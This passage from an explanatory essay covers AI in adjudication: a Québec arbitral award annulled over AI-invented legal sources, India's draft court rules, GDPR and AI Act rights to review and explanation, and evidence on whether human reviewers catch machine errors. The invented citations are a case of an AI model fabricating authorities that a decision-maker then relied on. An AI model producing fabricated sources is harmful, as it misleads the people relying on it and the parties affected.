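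The judge did not ban arbitrators from using AI or say how much of their work they may give it. All the legal sources behind the award's own reasoning were fictitious, and they were central to that reasoning. He therefore concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that this arbitrator had relied on AI too much, delegating his authority and abdicating his role of reviewing the result. He added that a court might reach a different conclusion if an arbitrator made minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, summarise the test in two steps. A court first asks whether the arbitrator broke the agreed procedure in a way that affects the integrity of the process, then how serious the breach was and whether it might have changed the award.

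Invented sources are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence that a machine made the decision. The arbitrator might have decided for himself that the notice was late and then used a chatbot to find support, as Fox used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants. The arbitrator would still have been at fault on Sheehan's reasoning. If he had looked for the cases, he would have found that they didn't exist and might have reconsidered.

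More seriously, this approach catches carelessness more easily than reliance on AI. Schafler and colleagues suspect that nobody would have discovered the AI's role if it had cited only real cases. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, also asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had used AI. As models make fewer mistakes, arbitrators will have more reason to rely on them, and the losing side will have less chance of noticing. American courts have yet to settle the issue. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man asked a federal court to set aside an award that he believed an arbitrator had drafted with AI, but the court dismissed the petition on jurisdictional grounds (Mondaq, *From Algorithms to Awards*).

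Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that if the parties themselves ask for an AI decision-maker, courts will have very little room to annul the result. The AAA's users consent to a preliminary decision by an AI and a review of it by a human arbitrator, so an arbitrator who signed without reading would break part of the agreement. The same commentary quotes a guideline from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, that is stricter than the AAA's process. It advises arbitrators not to give an AI tasks that the AAA designed its system to do, such as legal analysis or applying the law to the facts, if this could influence their decisions.

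### India's draft rules for courts

The Supreme Court of India published draft regulations on AI in courts on 3 June 2026. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* counts 57 regulations and describes them as the most detailed attempt by any judiciary to separate permitted from prohibited uses. Under the draft, AI must remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", and only the human decision-maker is accountable. A month later, the court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material that an AI had invented.

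Nearly everyone who writes about AI in courts accepts that a human should decide, but it is harder to say when assistance becomes deciding. In a survey by the law firm White & Case, cited in the Kluwer article, 66% of respondents supported using AI to summarise the parties' submissions. Even a summary can affect the outcome by making some arguments look important and leaving others out, so there is good reason to let the parties correct it, as the AAA does.

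One of the draft regulations would bar anyone from submitting an AI's output to a court as an independent source of evidence without fully disclosing that an AI had generated it. A similar rule for government agencies would have required Fox to tell McDonald where his rationales came from, but not necessarily to reveal the prompt. The regulations were still a draft in mid-September 2026, and they contain very little else about how lawyers and parties may use AI.

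### European rights to review and explanation

People who never agreed to a machine's involvement need rights that don't depend on a contract. In the European Union, the main one is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

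The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that an organisation could avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants whose scores were too low.

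The judges worried that people would be left unprotected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated. McMahon addressed the same problem for those who use an AI's output when she held in the humanities grants case that an agency that adopts an AI's classifications makes them its own. After the SCHUFA ruling, an employer who rejected nearly every applicant given a low score by an AI system would have trouble arguing in Europe that a human had made the decisions.

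In February 2025 the Court of Justice also strengthened the right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

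The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for credit scoring, for recruitment, and for helping judges research or apply the law. Akin Gump notes that the category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 86 gives people harmed by a decision based on such a system the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

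People can't yet rely on most of this. According to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, hiring and dispute resolution, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may also be of little use before December 2027.

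None of these rights helps someone whose spouse, or opponent on X, quotes a chatbot against them, because quoting a chatbot isn't a decision with legal effects. Article 22 also protects only individuals, so a scholarly association that lost a grant could not have used it.

### Whether human review catches mistakes

All of these procedures rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Reviewers defer to wrong recommendations, and when they overrule the machine, they are often wrong to do so. Green also objects that oversight policies give agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems, on the assumption that a caseworker will catch the errors. He would require an agency to justify using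 an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public approves the system.

The LSAT experiment on AI advice supports both Green and his critics. Out of 100 questions, participants who saw the model's answers with explanations corrected about 19 of its 40 mistakes and changed about 6 of its 60 right answers to wrong ones. They missed more than half of the model's errors but still did better than the model alone.

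Review becomes less useful as the machine improves. Let *p* be the share of cases that the machine gets right, and suppose that reviewers always correct 47.5% of its mistakes and spoil 10.8% of its right answers, as they did in the experiment. Then review improves accuracy only if

0.475 × (1 − *p*) > 0.108 × *p*,

which holds when *p* is below about 81%. If the machine were right 95% of the time, the same reviewers would reduce accuracy to about 87%. Real reviewers would probably learn to overrule such a machine less often, and an experienced arbitrator might do much better than the participants in an online experiment. But a human signature doesn't guarantee an improvement, and it is possible for a reviewer to make a good system worse.

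One reply to Green is that people do catch errors when they have the motive and knowledge to look for them. McDonald spotted bad rationales in the grants case, although he then deferred to the officials who wanted the grants cancelled. A right to contest lets the person with the most to lose check the decision, and that person may also know things that a reviewer doesn't. A bank employee may approve a refusal based on somebody else's debts, but the applicant will recognise the mistake as soon as she sees the reason. Explanations therefore matter a great deal to review, and it is a pity that the AAA's users can't comment on the analysis of the key issues.

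The reply doesn't help people who aren't told about the machine, such as the grant recipients, and it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence. An organisation could test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts in mock cases and counting how many the reviewers find. For the AI arbitrator, the results would be more informative than the projected savings.

### What a fair citation would disclose

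Most people who quote a chatbot in an argument will never use a formal procedure, but they can still give the other side enough information to challenge the verdict. Five disclosures would cover most of the problems with quoted verdicts, though researchers have tested some better than others.

| What the citer discloses | Why it matters | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt and any earlier conversation | The wording may have steered the answer | Rewording often changes verdicts. People who saw a campaign chatbot's instructions were about half as persuaded. |
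| The system and its version, and whether it was an app or an API | Models differ, and companies change them | Models' verdicts differ. Naming Grok split people's reactions along party lines. Disclosing the version seems to be untested. |
| Every run, including the discarded ones | The citer may have kept only a favourable answer | Researchers have measured how stable answers are, but not how audiences react to a full set. |
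| Both sides' accounts | The model may have heard only one story | With both accounts in the prompt, hiding the asker's identity made two models much less biased, but the disputes were invented. |
| The citer's stake | The citer may have wanted a particular answer | Seemingly untested for AI verdicts. Results for human advisers are discouraging. |

The result for prompts is promising but doesn't carry over directly, because an ordinary citer's leading prompt might look harmless. Citers also can't disclose what they haven't seen, such as the operator's system prompt or the extra text that Convovo found in its requests to Grok.

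Disclosing a stake can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse as a result. Someone who posts a verdict with "obviously I'm biased here" may likewise feel freer to choose a flattering one. Limiting what the citer can choose is safer than relying on the audience to correct for the bias.

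Even when someone publishes a full set of answers, as Judge Newsom did, readers have to trust that there weren't any others. Two people can avoid this problem by agreeing on the question, the system and the number of runs before anyone asks. Each writes their own account, they paste both in under neutral names, and they keep all the answers. If one person won't take part, the other can at least post the prompt and offer to run it again with the missing account added. This takes a few minutes, but nobody seems to have tested whether people in a real quarrel would agree to it, or would accept an answer that went against them.
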